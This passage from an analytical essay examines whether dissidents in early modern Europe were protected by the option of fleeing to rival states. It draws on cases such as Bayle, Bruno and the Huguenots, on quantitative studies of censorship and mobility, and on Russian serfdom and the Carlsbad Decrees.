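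Pierre Bayle (1647–1707), a French sceptic, fared better in exile because he found a place to settle. When the French authorities closed the Protestant university where he taught, he took a post in Rotterdam, at a school founded by French Protestant refugees. In Paris the public hangman burned one of his books, which gave it enormous publicity. But his brother Jacob was still in France and died in jail there, reputedly because the authorities could not reach Bayle himself. A dissident deciding whether to leave therefore also had to consider what the ruler might do to the family he left behind.

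Rotterdam wasn't especially tolerant either. Bayle's critics there accused him of obscenity and of favouring atheists, and he agreed to cut the most offensive passages from a book. So many buyers complained that the publisher reprinted the original text as an appendix. Bayle lost his chair in 1693 but went on living peacefully in the Netherlands, protected by the international reputation of his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*.

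Johann Joachim Becher (1635–1682), a German alchemist and engineer, was a highly skilled bargainer. He worked as a court scientist and counsellor for the Elector of Bavaria, the Holy Roman Emperor and several smaller princes, and moved on whenever his rivals at one court got the better of him. In Vienna he even played the Emperor off against the imperial treasury. When he ran out of German patrons, he went to England. Becher was escaping professional enemies more than persecution, and he could do so because several courts wanted his services.

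Lorenzo Valla (1407–1457) used both methods. He was an Italian scholar who proved that the Donation of Constantine, a document supporting the popes' claims to worldly power, was a forgery. After falling out with his colleagues in Pavia, he moved to Naples, where King Alfonso protected him from Pope Eugenius and the local Inquisition, though he still once had to flee to Barcelona. Then Eugenius died, and in 1447 the next pope made Valla papal secretary. As with Wolff, a change of ruler helped him as much as any of his moves.

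People who fled could suffer great losses even when they escaped. The Moravian educational reformer Comenius (1592–1670) escaped one war after another and lost his family and his books along the way. Bernardino Ochino (1487–1564), an Italian preacher, fled the Roman Inquisition to Geneva and later reached England, but had to leave when the Catholic Mary Tudor took the throne. Zurich later expelled him. Poland did too, at the urging of the papacy, which shows that suppression did sometimes reach across borders. He had offended Catholics and most Protestants alike, so he repeatedly had to look for a new power willing to shelter him, until he died in Moravia.

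### Books that travelled without their authors

A forbidden book could cross a border more easily than its author could. After the church banned Galileo's *Dialogo*, a publisher in Protestant Strasbourg reissued it in 1635, and his *Discorsi* came out in Leiden, also Protestant, in 1638. Smugglers had carried both texts out of Italy. Books printed abroad also came back into the countries that had banned them, which in Mokyr's view made the lists of prohibited books essentially meaningless.

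Spinoza's publisher printed the *Tractatus* in Amsterdam but put "Hamburg" on the title page to mislead the censors. The false imprint was plausible only because so many books really did come from other jurisdictions.

Smuggling saved Galileo's arguments, but the Inquisition had already forced him to recant, and he spent his last years under house arrest. Mokyr wants to explain the growth of knowledge, so he sees the case largely as failed suppression. If the concern is protecting people, the suppression succeeded, even though the arguments got out. Bans became less useful to rulers as more books got through. This change came too late for Galileo but may have helped later authors.

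### When exit failed

Mokyr calls the period's executions exceptions and says the victims "had been careless". This explanation is too easy, because almost anyone a ruler catches can look careless afterwards. It also leaves out the different ways in which exit failed to protect people.

Michael Servetus was a Spanish physician who denied the doctrine of the Trinity. He escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, but Protestant Geneva arrested him and burned him at the stake. He could travel between rival powers, but neither would take him in. Catholics and Calvinists were at war for much of the following half-century, yet both thought that a man who denied the Trinity deserved to die. This shared belief was enough to deny him refuge without a treaty between them.

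Giordano Bruno, an Italian philosopher and former friar, lived abroad for years in both Catholic and Protestant countries. In 1591 he returned to Italy at the invitation of a Venetian nobleman, who then denounced him to the Inquisition. Venice, which had admitted Bruno, was independent of the pope and often at odds with him, but it extradited Bruno to Rome in a plain case of collusion between rival powers. Rome executed him in 1600.

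The French logician Petrus Ramus (1515–1572) tried most of the available ways to protect himself. He attacked Aristotle so fiercely that the authorities banned him from teaching philosophy, until his friend the Cardinal of Lorraine got the ban lifted. He fled Paris several times. While he was touring Switzerland, Calvin's successor warned him to stay away from Geneva, which was no friendlier to critics of Aristotle. In 1572 he was back in Paris, where the king had promised him personal protection, and he died in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. Ramus had somewhere else to go, but he relied on the king's restraint, and once he was inside Paris he had no way to make the king keep his word.

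Tommaso Campanella (1568–1639), an Italian friar, couldn't reach a refuge until after he had spent 27 years in prison in Naples. He had received a life sentence in 1599 for conspiring against Spanish rule, not for heresy. Foreign princes eased his conditions enough for him to write seven books in prison. One of these princes, Emperor Rudolf, belonged to the same Habsburg family that ruled Naples, so his help looks more like a favor between relatives than pressure from a rival. Rivalry helped Campanella only after his release, when he got into trouble again. The French ambassador helped him leave Italy, and Paris welcomed him, partly because France enjoyed embarrassing the Spanish.

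Mokyr counts Ramus, who was murdered, and Campanella, who was imprisoned for 27 years, among his "ten successful rebels" because their innovations survived and caught on. That is a reasonable standard for a historian of ideas, but it doesn't measure personal safety.

### 1,185 careers

To get beyond anecdotes, Mokyr collected data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, using the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the Galileo Project, a database by the historian Richard Westfall. He measured how many times each person moved, whether they died outside their country of birth, and how far apart their places of birth and death were. He defined dying abroad both broadly, counting any move from one state to another, even within Italy, and narrowly, treating Britain, Germany and Italy as single countries.

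| Born | People | Mean moves | Died abroad, broad measure | Died abroad, narrow measure | Mean distance, miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 79 | 4.23 | 45% | 21% | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 127 | 4.82 | 50% | 26% | 265 |
| 1550–1600 | 163 | 3.87 | 46% | 22% | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 219 | 3.37 | 24% | 14% | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 215 | 3.31 | 32% | 12% | 305 |
| 1700–1750 | 382 | 3.62 | 34% | 16% | 384 |
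| All | 1,185 | 3.72 | 36% | 17% | 317 |

These people moved an average of 3.72 times in their lives. The average peaked at 4.82 for those born between 1500 and 1550 and was lower afterwards. British and French people, who moved less than most, made up about a quarter of those born in the peak period and more than half of those born after 1700. But the fall doesn't simply reflect this change in the sample. When Mokyr adjusted for region of birth and length of life, the gap between those born in the peak period and those born after 1700 was 1.3 moves, slightly more than the unadjusted 1.2.

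The figures are much less informative about persecution. Mokyr labelled the paper incomplete and preliminary, and his count of moves includes domestic ones, so a student who went from Lyon to Paris counts the same as Bayle leaving for Rotterdam. People moved for education and work as well as for freedom, and Mokyr thought it unrealistic to separate these causes without studying each life carefully. The biographical dictionaries he used also omit anyone whom a ruler silenced before he wrote anything memorable, so the data can't show how often exit failed.

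The three measures also agree less well than Mokyr says. The share of people who died more than 500 miles from home fell from 19% to 14%, but the mean distance between birthplace and place of death was higher at the end of the period than at the beginning, though a few very long journeys can raise a mean.

Geography causes another difficulty. Mokyr describes mobility as extremely high in Germany and Italy, which both had many small states. Germans moved more than average, at 5.09 times each, but Italians moved less, at 3.33. Many Italians died abroad on the broad measure because a foreign state was so close. They died an average of 200 miles from their birthplace, compared with 349 for the British. The closeness of borders partly supports his argument, since it makes exit easier, but it also raises the count of border crossings wherever there are more borders.

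### A threat that leaves no trace

Mokyr interprets the decline in mobility as a sign of success. He suggests that people moved less, even though travel was getting easier, because they no longer needed to flee. In his lecture slides *Engines of Growth*, he writes that everyone came to know that intellectuals could leave, and that by 1700 persecution had become perfunctory. His example is the French philosopher Helvétius. In 1758 the Paris theologians condemned Helvétius's book *De l'Esprit*, and the authorities burned it in public. Helvétius spent time in England and Potsdam, and by 1765 he was home and back in favour.

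An effective threat of exit and an irrelevant one can produce the same number of departures. As in Gehlbach's model, few people leave if their ruler treats them well enough to keep them, or if they are trapped. But few people leave, too, if rulers have become tolerant for some unrelated reason, such as exhaustion after the religious wars or a feeling that astronomy no longer threatens the church. Mokyr acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that some major innovators never had to seek refuge, because their rulers had realised early that suppression wouldn't work. But if both flight and the absence of flight count as support for a theory, it needs some other kind of evidence.

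The timing of the decline in movement only partly fits Mokyr's view that persecution gave way to greater tolerance after about 1650. People born between 1550 and 1600, the generation of Galileo and Campanella, already made about one fewer move on average than the generation before them, although many of them lived through the Thirty Years War. The share who died abroad, a broad measure, fits his view better. It was still 46% for that generation and fell to 24% for the next. Wolff's expulsion in 1723 fits badly, since a king who had learned that persecution was futile would be unlikely to threaten to hang a famous professor.

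Better evidence would come from cases where nobody moved but the threat of leaving was recorded. In 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, once a student of Galileo, received lucrative offers from Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland. Grand Duke Ferdinando de' Medici responded with a counteroffer and made him court mathematician, as Mokyr reports. A count of moves would miss this episode, but the sequence of offer and counteroffer makes it fairly clear that the Grand Duke was reacting to the risk of losing him. Voltaire prepared for a possible exit in the 1750s by buying an estate at Ferney, in France but close enough to the Swiss border for a quick escape. Such preparations show that a dissident took the option of leaving seriously, but they do not show that the king did.

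Letters and council minutes could show that a ruler left somebody alone to keep him from going abroad. Sudden changes in whether dissidents could leave would be even more useful evidence. Suppose a neighbouring state that used to shelter refugees falls to a conqueror or agrees to send them back. If the ruler had been holding back because his dissidents could leave, he should soon start treating them worse, even though his beliefs haven't changed. If he had simply become tolerant, his treatment of them should change little.

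A historian could also compare an author who wrote in Latin and had readers all over Europe with a village preacher who held the same forbidden opinion under the same ruler. A tolerant ruler would leave both alone, while a ruler who worried only about departures would spare the author and punish the preacher, although powerful friends at home could also explain the author's safety. The comparison would be difficult because archives hold many letters about men like Viviani but very little about village preachers.

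## Statistical tests of fragmentation and mobility in Europe

Economists have tested parts of the exit argument with data on thousands of books, textile firms and careers. None of the studies below covers the whole chain from rival states to restrained rulers. They mostly measure outcomes for society, such as productivity, publications and the growth of cities, which can improve while dissidents are in prison. Evidence that repression harmed society therefore does not show that anyone was safe from it.

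### The Huguenots in Prussia

In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants, the Huguenots, religious freedom since 1598. *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung 2014) reports that the king expected only debtors and people without property or skills to leave. France punished emigration with life imprisonment, slavery or death, and about 200,000 people left anyway. The king's misjudgment is a counterexample to Kant's assumption that rulers know their own interest.

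Three weeks later Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia, grandfather of the king who expelled Wolff, invited the Huguenots to his lands. They would pay only the consumption tax for 15 years. They could take over abandoned houses for free, borrow money to start businesses, and ignore the guilds for at least ten years. He was offering newcomers a special rate, as a rival ruler can in the simple economic model. He also shared the Huguenots' Reformed faith, though most of his subjects did not. Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came to a country of about 1.5 million people. In February 1686, four months after the revocation, he began to turn away those who were unskilled.

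Prussia kept yearly lists of the Huguenot refugees in its French colonies, and Hornung matched the list for 1700 with an 1802 survey of all 750 Prussian textile manufactories. Firms produced about 1.5% more from the same workers, looms and materials for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in their town's population in 1700. Huguenots made up 5.8% of the average host town, so the typical gain was 8 or 9%.

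This comparison would mislead if officials had sent the refugees to towns that were already good at making cloth. But officials mostly wanted to refill towns that the Thirty Years' War and the plague had emptied. Hornung therefore used each town's wartime losses to predict its Huguenot share, and used only the part of the share that the losses could explain. With the fullest data on losses, which cover 186 firms, this gave an estimate of 1.7%, close to the simple comparison. However, wartime losses predict the Huguenot share rather poorly. The usual test of their strength gives 5.7, and researchers normally want at least 10. When Hornung counted Huguenot textile workers instead of all Huguenots, the test gave 15.4 and the method again agreed with the simple comparison, so the effect on Prussia looks fairly solid.

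The implications for France are less clear, because Hornung measured Prussia's gain and not France's loss. Teaching Prussians to use a stocking loom did not remove that knowledge from France. The gain was also slow. Many of the large manufactories that Huguenots founded with Prussian subsidies closed soon after the subsidies ended, since few Prussians could afford luxury goods, and the knowledge spread gradually through apprentices and smaller workshops. No king in 1685 would have been deterred by what Prussian textile firms might achieve in 1802. For the shorter run, the historian Jersch-Wenzel used a 1709 calculation by Magdeburg's city council to estimate that each Huguenot brought in about ten thalers a year, roughly what the state collected from any other subject. If the same held in France, Louis had lost 200,000 ordinary taxpayers, a real but not frightening loss for a large kingdom.

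The case is much better evidence of refuge. Hornung cites an estimate that 45% of the Huguenots who came to Prussia were small artisans and craftsmen, 20% were workers and apprentices, 15% were farmers and only 5% were nobles. So refuge in a rival state extended well beyond the famous scholars and court scientists Mokyr describes, though it did nothing to stop the persecution.

### Whether a ban stopped at the border

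The best statistical evidence is against Mokyr's view that the church's lists of prohibited books were close to meaningless because forbidden books came back in from abroad. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, combined the Catholic indexes of the sixteenth century with a catalogue of all known books printed in Europe up to 1650. They counted how often printers in each city published each author in each decade, and compared banned authors with authors not on the list, before and after the ban. A general loss of interest in older books should show up in both groups.

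Take any author whom the Paris index of 1544 would ban, and any printing city within 500 kilometres of Paris. The chance that the city printed him in a given decade was 2.3% before the index. Afterwards it fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or about two thirds. The estimates also differ between cities under the authority that issued the index and cities under other rulers:

| Index | Chance of printing a banned author before the ban | Change inside the jurisdiction (points) | Change outside it (points) |
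|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −1.2 | −0.2 |

(The chance before the ban is an average over all the cities in the sample, which is why the fall inside Venice's territory can be larger than 1.9 points.)

Becker and colleagues conclude that the indexes worked only in the jurisdictions that issued them, but their estimates partly contradict this. The Munich index had no clear effect outside Bavaria. The Paris index, however, also reduced printing under other rulers, by more than half as much as in France. One likely reason is that the rulers were banning the same people. Paris, Louvain, Portugal and Venice all issued indexes between 1544 and 1549, and the Low Countries, where the Louvain index applied, are within 500 kilometres of Paris.

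The Spanish index had almost no measurable effect, and Becker and colleagues think this is because the Inquisition had already kept Protestant writing out of print. Spanish printers had hardly ever published the leading Protestants.

Later indexes made no difference to the printing of listed Protestant authors, compared with unlisted Protestants. The indexes of Rome and Parma still reduced the printing of other banned authors. This fits the idea that by then states backed Protestants but not Catholic dissenters. But the evidence is weak, because printers near Rome had published almost no Protestants even before the ban, so there was little printing left to reduce.

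Printers had fewer options than authors, because a press is harder to move across a border than a manuscript. After every index except that of Paris, publishers who had printed banned authors became 1.5 to 3 percentage points more likely to stop printing altogether.

### Scholars who changed the subject

A scholar who fears the censor can also stay where he is and write about something else, and histories of exile or protest will miss him. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure how much knowledge Italy lost this way in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. They compiled a list of members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750, counted each person's publications in modern library catalogues, and recorded whose books the church had banned.

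Italian scholars began well ahead of other Europeans and ended far behind. Their median number of publications, counting every edition, fell from 93 for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749. In Spain and Portugal the median fell from 47 to 6, while in Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137. In the sixteenth century the Italian authors whom the church censored were much more productive on average than the rest, but the gap later shrank, either because the best authors had moved to safe subjects or because the church had changed its policy.

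To separate these effects, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books that the previous one left. Authors and printers choose between conformist and non-conformist work, and the church removes some of the non-conformist books. Removing only 18% of them cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries. With fewer such books, the next generation has fewer good non-conformist ideas to build on, so even more people choose conformist work. Without censorship, average log publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. This average uses logarithms to keep a few very productive authors from dominating it, so the figure does not mean 43% more books. About half of the effect of censorship came from people switching to conformist work.

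The 43% estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe an uncensored Italy. War, plague, powerful guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic also hurt Italy in the same centuries. Blasutto and de la Croix do allow for the economy. They estimate that average log publications would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen by about 20%, a much smaller effect than that of censorship. One of their checks uses Becker and colleagues' measure of how well censors enforced the ban, so the two studies are not fully independent.

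I find the direction of the result believable, but it gives little support to the idea that losses restrain rulers.

Italian learning suffered, but the church wanted conformity, and in the model it got conformity with a loss it was willing to accept. The figures also don't measure how much danger anyone was in. As Blasutto and de la Croix point out, censorship can work even when authors do not risk their lives. An Italian who gave up atomism for a safer subject may have lived quite securely, but readers never saw the book he would have written.

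### Where famous people moved

Becker and colleagues also asked whether famous people preferred cities that printed forbidden books. From a German biographical dictionary, they took 3,670 people born before 1650 with known places of birth and death. Of these, 79% died somewhere other than their birthplace. The researchers treated the place of death as the last place of work. This was usually right in the cases they could check, but it was wrong for Martin Luther, who died while visiting his birthplace and would therefore count as never having moved.

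With total printing held constant, cities that printed more banned books attracted more famous people, but the relationship is weak. A hundred extra banned books in a decade went with about 0.12 extra arrivals, and the average city in the sample printed only about two banned books a decade. The result is only just significant at the 10 percent level. Catholic cities that printed more banned books also lost slightly fewer of their famous natives. In Protestant cities, banned books made no difference, which makes sense if the index meant little there.

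The pattern was clearest for people in business and a broad group that included theologians, but absent for scientists, who matter most to Mokyr's argument. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a free press may attract writers, but a city where controversial writers already live will also print controversial books. In a later summary, *The unintended consequences of censorship*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) write that censorship encouraged creative people to move away, but these correlations cannot establish that.

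In the same data, defiant cities appear to have grown faster. A city whose share of banned books rose by one standard deviation more than average after 1550 had about 7.5% more people in 1600. However, the working paper's formula subtracts the later share from the earlier one, so a positive number would mean a city had complied. This is probably a misprint, but if it isn't, compliant cities grew faster. Becker and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Serafinelli and Tabellini that links famous people and city growth to institutions protecting economic and political freedom. If free cities attracted talent and also grew for other reasons, the newcomers may explain only part of the growth.

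### Venice after 1547

Direct evidence on whether rivalry restrained rulers is much scarcer. A good test would need a sudden change in outside circumstances, and Venice comes close to providing one. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, reports that Venetian printers worked almost without censorship until 1547. Then the balance of power in Europe shifted, Venice entered a new relationship with the papacy, and serious censorship followed. Blasutto and de la Croix report that the study found a lasting fall in publication.

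The timing suggests that Venice's earlier tolerance had depended at least partly on its freedom to ignore the pope. But Venice's position among the powers changed in 1547, while its printers' ability to leave did not. The episode therefore supports the first link of the chain, the independence of the powers, but gives little evidence about whether a ruler behaves better for fear of losing people. The distinction hardly mattered to a printer in the city, who had been safe because of a balance between states that he could not influence, and who lost that safety when the balance shifted.

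### Scheidel and the comparison with China

The historian Walter Scheidel makes the largest claim for fragmentation. He argues in *Escape from Rome*, excerpted at length in michaelgheller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, that modern growth could not have begun without competitive fragmentation. After Rome fell, no empire again controlled most of Europe, while successive dynasties in China rebuilt empires on that scale. European states were similar enough in strength that they kept pressuring each other and none could conquer the rest. Because the states lasted, improvements in any of them could accumulate, and others had to copy them or fall behind. An emperor without equal rivals had less to gain from change and mostly needed to keep what he had.

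Scheidel recognises that rivalry between states can also make them more oppressive. The Warring States of ancient China competed fiercely and became more centralised and autocratic. He thinks most of Europe avoided this because power was also divided inside each state. Kings, lords, the church and merchants each controlled something the others needed, so they had to bargain. In this account rulers restrained themselves mainly because people at home could refuse to cooperate, which is closer to voice than to exit. A lord with soldiers or a merchant with money could bargain this way, but a village heretic could not, because he had nothing to withhold.

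Scheidel's description of empire fits poorly with Karayalcin's model, in which an emperor takes more than competing kings do. In his account, emperors limited central taxation and left local elites largely alone, since they had neither the means nor much reason to reach further into society. He credits the Chinese system with helping to provide "peace and basic welfare for a large population", though not with disruptive innovation. If he is right, Europe's divisions helped to produce industrial growth, but for long periods an ordinary family may have been safer in the Chinese empire.

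Song China (960–1279) is the obvious counterexample to the link between fragmentation and growth, since it was a large state that was unusually inventive and had movable type in the eleventh century. Scheidel replies that the Song faced stronger rivals than most dynasties and strengthened their state in response. Critics can also point to regions that had many states but no industrial revolution. Scheidel answers that some systems of states were not really competitive, and that many medieval European states were too weak to fight more than modest wars.

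Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can always say that an innovative empire had serious rivals, or that the states in a stagnant, divided region were too weak to compete. A fair test would measure competition beforehand, for example by the number and strength of a state's neighbours, and only then look at growth. Even such a test would be limited by the fact that the Industrial Revolution began only once. Scheidel also traces Europe's divisions partly to its mountains, which could have affected its economy in other ways.

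Britain's high taxes are a more direct problem for protection by exit. If rulers had to keep taxes low to retain mobile subjects, the most successful state in the system should not have been one of the most heavily taxed. Scheidel's theory can readily explain this, because it holds that competition rewards states that can raise money and soldiers, and Britain did so by bargaining with Parliament. But defending the claim about growth this way means giving up the claim that competition restrained rulers. Britons did get protection in return for their taxes, but they needed much of it only because of neighbouring states.

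Borders also made trade more expensive, since a merchant shipping grain down a river through six principalities might have to pay six tolls. The number of states therefore cannot measure how much people gained from having so many.

### The cost of war

Hornung compared the populations of Prussian towns before and after the Thirty Years War to predict where officials would send the Huguenots. His comparison also measures the harm rivalry did. The average town lost about half its people. Much of the loss came from plague, spread by roaming troops, returning soldiers and peasants fleeing to the towns. The worst-hit territories did not regain their old population until the mid-eighteenth century.

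Frederick William offered the refugees houses that war had emptied. He was generous because he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers, partly to replace those lost to war. The gain from taking in refugees and the loss from war are hard to weigh against each other, but they are not of similar size. A town that took in Huguenots had textile firms that were perhaps 9% more productive a century later, while the average town in the war data had lost half its inhabitants within a generation.

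Scheidel acknowledges this, writing that "humanity paid a staggering price for modernity" and that Europeans treated each other as horribly as they treated people elsewhere, but he still welcomes the result. That is a defensible judgement about growth, since billions of people later lived longer and richer lives. But the people who died in the 1630s did not benefit, and a person deciding whether to live among rival powers would want to know the chance of being among those who die.

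War could also undo a successful escape. One large group of Huguenots fled France and settled in Mannheim, on the Rhine. In 1689 French troops captured the town, and the whole colony had to move again. Prussian officials resettled the colonists in Magdeburg, which the Thirty Years War had almost completely destroyed and where plague had killed another 2,650 people in 1683.

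## Historical cases in which exit was closed

The Huguenots at Mannheim lost their refuge when an army took the town, but exit can also close without a siege. A ruler can stop people from leaving, rival rulers can agree not to take each other's people, a rival can withdraw, or every rival can refuse entry. Each has happened at a known date, so one can compare how people lived before and after.

### Russian peasants lose the right to move

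*The Sudebnik of 1497*, the law code of Grand Prince Ivan III, allowed a Russian peasant to leave his landlord once a year, in the week before or the week after St George's Day in autumn. He first had to pay for the house he had lived in. The charge was a quarter of a rouble if he had stayed one year and rose to a maximum of one rouble after four. In forest areas it was half as much.

The government took this right away in stages. According to Milestone Documents' *Great Muscovite Law Code*, Ivan IV declared a "prohibited year" in parts of Novgorod province in 1570, when no peasant could move even if he had paid everything he owed. By the 1580s prohibited years were normal, and the last year of free movement was 1602. Peasants could still run away, and until 1636 a landlord had only five years to reclaim them. The limit then rose to nine years, and later to ten for runaways and fifteen for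 peasants whom another landlord had carried off by force.

A landlord who hid a runaway peasant until the time limit for reclaiming him expired could keep him for good. This suited the great landowners, who had the means to hide people. The smaller landholders, who held their estates in return for military service, wanted the limit abolished. After riots in Moscow in 1648, the government gave way. The *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*, the law code of January 1649, required landlords to return fugitive peasants "without any statute of limitations".

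The new rules worked largely by penalising landlords who took in runaways. A landlord had to pay the peasant's former landlord ten roubles for each year he kept the peasant, to cover taxes and lost income. He also had to hand over the peasant's family, belongings and grain. If he swore falsely that he had no runaway, he faced three days of flogging and a year in prison. If a newcomer claimed to be free, the landlord had to check the story and take him to Moscow or one of three other cities for registration.

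Marrying a runaway was risky too. If a peasant's daughter fled and married a widower on another estate, officials sent her back along with her husband and their children, but his children from his first marriage stayed behind.

Some peasants crossed into Swedish or Polish-Lithuanian territory, so rival powers were within reach. The code denied freedom to any who came back. It was also unclear whether peasants who left would find better terms abroad, since Polish-Lithuanian landlords had enserfed their own peasants by the end of the sixteenth century, as the economist Evsey Domar notes in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969).

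After 1649, peasants could still leave, but only with the landlord's permission and at a price he set. A landlord could charge a fee for letting a woman marry on another estate, and the owner of a hereditary estate could free a peasant altogether. In 1497, by contrast, peasants had decided for themselves whether to leave, and the law had set the price.

### Why scarce workers lost their freedom in one place and gained it in another

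Domar argued that Russian peasants lost their freedom because there were too few of them relative to the land. Where land is plentiful and anybody can start a farm, a hired worker will demand about as much as he could earn on his own farm. That is nearly everything he produces, which leaves almost nothing for a landlord who doesn't work. Owning all the land doesn't help landlords much, because they will bid against each other for workers until wages absorb the surplus. They can live off the peasants only if the peasants can't move. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but not all three. The American North, for example, had free land and free farmers but few landlords.

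Russia needed landlords because it was often at war. Domar, drawing on the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky, counts 50 years of war against Poland-Lithuania and Sweden between 1492 and 1595, besides continual fighting with the Crimean Tatars. The government couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates, which were worth little without peasants. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, then opened up better land, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. Military competition therefore gave the government a strong reason to tie peasants to the land, whereas in Karayalcin's model competition between states makes rulers treat their subjects better.

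Competition between landlords had protected the peasants for a time. The great magnates attracted them with privileges and protection, and wanted them to be free to move. Ivan IV's attacks and the civil wars of 1598–1613 weakened the magnates, who had been the peasants' most useful allies. Peasant communities also objected to departures, because each village owed its taxes jointly and had to cover a departed member's share until the next census. Departures therefore harmed those who stayed, contrary to Buchanan's argument that people who can leave protect those who stay.

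Domar readily admitted that his theory was incomplete. Plentiful land produces free farmers unless a government intervenes, and he could not predict when one would. The Black Death, which reached Western Europe in the late 1340s, was a particular problem for him. It made labour scarce, yet serfdom did not come back in England. He suggested that English landowners were too divided to press for it, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract other people's. (*Contagious Coercion* (2023), a paper on plague and serfdom in the Baltic region, credits Domar with blaming the Black Death for serfdom in Eastern Europe. In the 1969 version of his argument, though, the Russian case rests on war and migration.)

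*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains how labor scarcity can have either effect. Employers in its model can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing a job more painful, such as guards, courts that favor them or confiscated identity papers. A worker who refuses gets what he could get elsewhere minus the harm the employer can do to him, so the employer needs to offer him only that much.

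Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to force them to work. It also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. The reason for the second effect is less obvious. Employers in the model get more effort by paying for success, so the harder people work, the more often they have to be paid, and the more an employer saves by using threats to keep each payment low. A worker with good alternatives is expensive to motivate. The employer settles for less effort, and force is then worth less to him. Such a worker gains twice. Suppose his outside option is worth 10 and the employer can do 4 worth of harm, which leaves him with 6. If the option improves to 12 and the employer cuts back to 3, the worker gets 9, a gain of 3 from an improvement of 2. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

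Whether labor scarcity leads to more coercion depends on whether it does more to improve workers' opportunities elsewhere or to raise the price of what they produce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western European serfs had much better opportunities after the Black Death, particularly in towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and Western demand kept the price of its crops high. They offer this as a plausible reading of the history and do not test it. In their model, coercion can also spread because someone who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another. Each landlord who uses force therefore makes leaving less attractive for everyone else's workers.

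Russia fits this explanation only partly, because its peasants had good alternatives in the new lands and on the magnates' estates. The law code of 1649 overrode these alternatives by making force easier for landholders to use, since courts and officials now did much of the work of recovering runaways. But how easily landholders can use force depends on laws and institutions, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky, much like Domar, take as given. Economics explains fairly well why the smaller landholders wanted serfdom, but it took a political crisis to get them the law that imposed it.

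### German rulers agree on whom not to hire

When Prussia expelled the philosopher Christian Wolff in 1723, the neighbouring state of Hesse gave him a professorship. In 1819 the German states agreed to stop hiring professors whom another member state had expelled. A student named Karl Sand had murdered the playwright August von Kotzebue, and the Austrian minister Metternich used the murder to call a conference of the larger states at Carlsbad. The Diet, the joint assembly of the German Confederation, reluctantly approved the conference's resolutions that September.

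The *Carlsbad Resolutions*, in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's English text, committed governments to dismissing teachers who spread doctrines hostile to public order, and barred every other state in the Confederation from appointing them to a public institution. No other university could admit a student expelled at the government's prompting, or one who had left to avoid expulsion. If the Diet suppressed a newspaper, its editor could not run a similar one in any member state for five years.

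An agreement like this is hard to maintain, because any ruler can gain by quietly hiring a good professor whom the others have promised to shun. The Carlsbad agreement guarded against this in several ways. Each state answered to the whole Confederation for what its printers published, and the Diet could suppress a periodical in any state without appeal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Carlsbad Decrees*, the Confederation could also act against a state that failed to suppress revolutionary activity. A joint commission at Mainz investigated conspiracies for nearly eight years. Milestone Documents' *Carlsbad Decrees* reports proceedings against 161 people, 44 of whom were acquitted.

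The theologian Wilhelm de Wette was one of the first people affected by the change. He had written a letter of sympathy to Sand's mother, condemning the murder but defending her son's motives. The king of Prussia dismissed him from the University of Berlin on 2 October 1819, according to a biographical article on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. Now without a post, de Wette moved to Weimar. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Wette, Wilhelm Martin Leberecht de* records that he stayed there for three years before Basel, in Switzerland, offered him a chair in 1822.

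Wolff had a new post almost immediately, while de Wette waited three years and had to leave the Confederation to get one. One pair of careers proves little, since de Wette had defended an assassin's motives and might have struggled to find a job anyway. But the difference is what one would expect from the agreement. Exit had been easy for Wolff because he could continue his profession elsewhere. The agreement took that option from de Wette within the Confederation, though Weimar still let him live there.

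The agreement also had gaps. It required advance censorship only for periodicals and short works, so long books could still be printed under each state's ordinary laws. The Diet made the decrees permanent in 1824, but the states applied them unevenly. In 1837 the king of Hanover dismissed seven Göttingen professors, including Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm, and a few years later a new Prussian king invited the Grimms to Berlin.

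Rulers also made treaties to return fugitives. In 1833 Austria, Prussia and Russia, which had divided Poland among themselves and all feared Polish rebels, agreed to hand over people accused of political crimes. Prussia and Russia made a further extradition agreement in 1844 and another, for deserters and fugitives, in 1857. But in 1833 Belgium passed a law that exempted political offenders from extradition. Britain and Switzerland also stayed out of the system. Liang (1980), in *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914*, calls them the mavericks of European police cooperation and credits them with pioneering the right of asylum for political refugees in the 1830s. A few such countries were enough to protect a dissident who could reach them, but they were less help to a Polish deserter caught in Prussia.

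### France withdraws from North America

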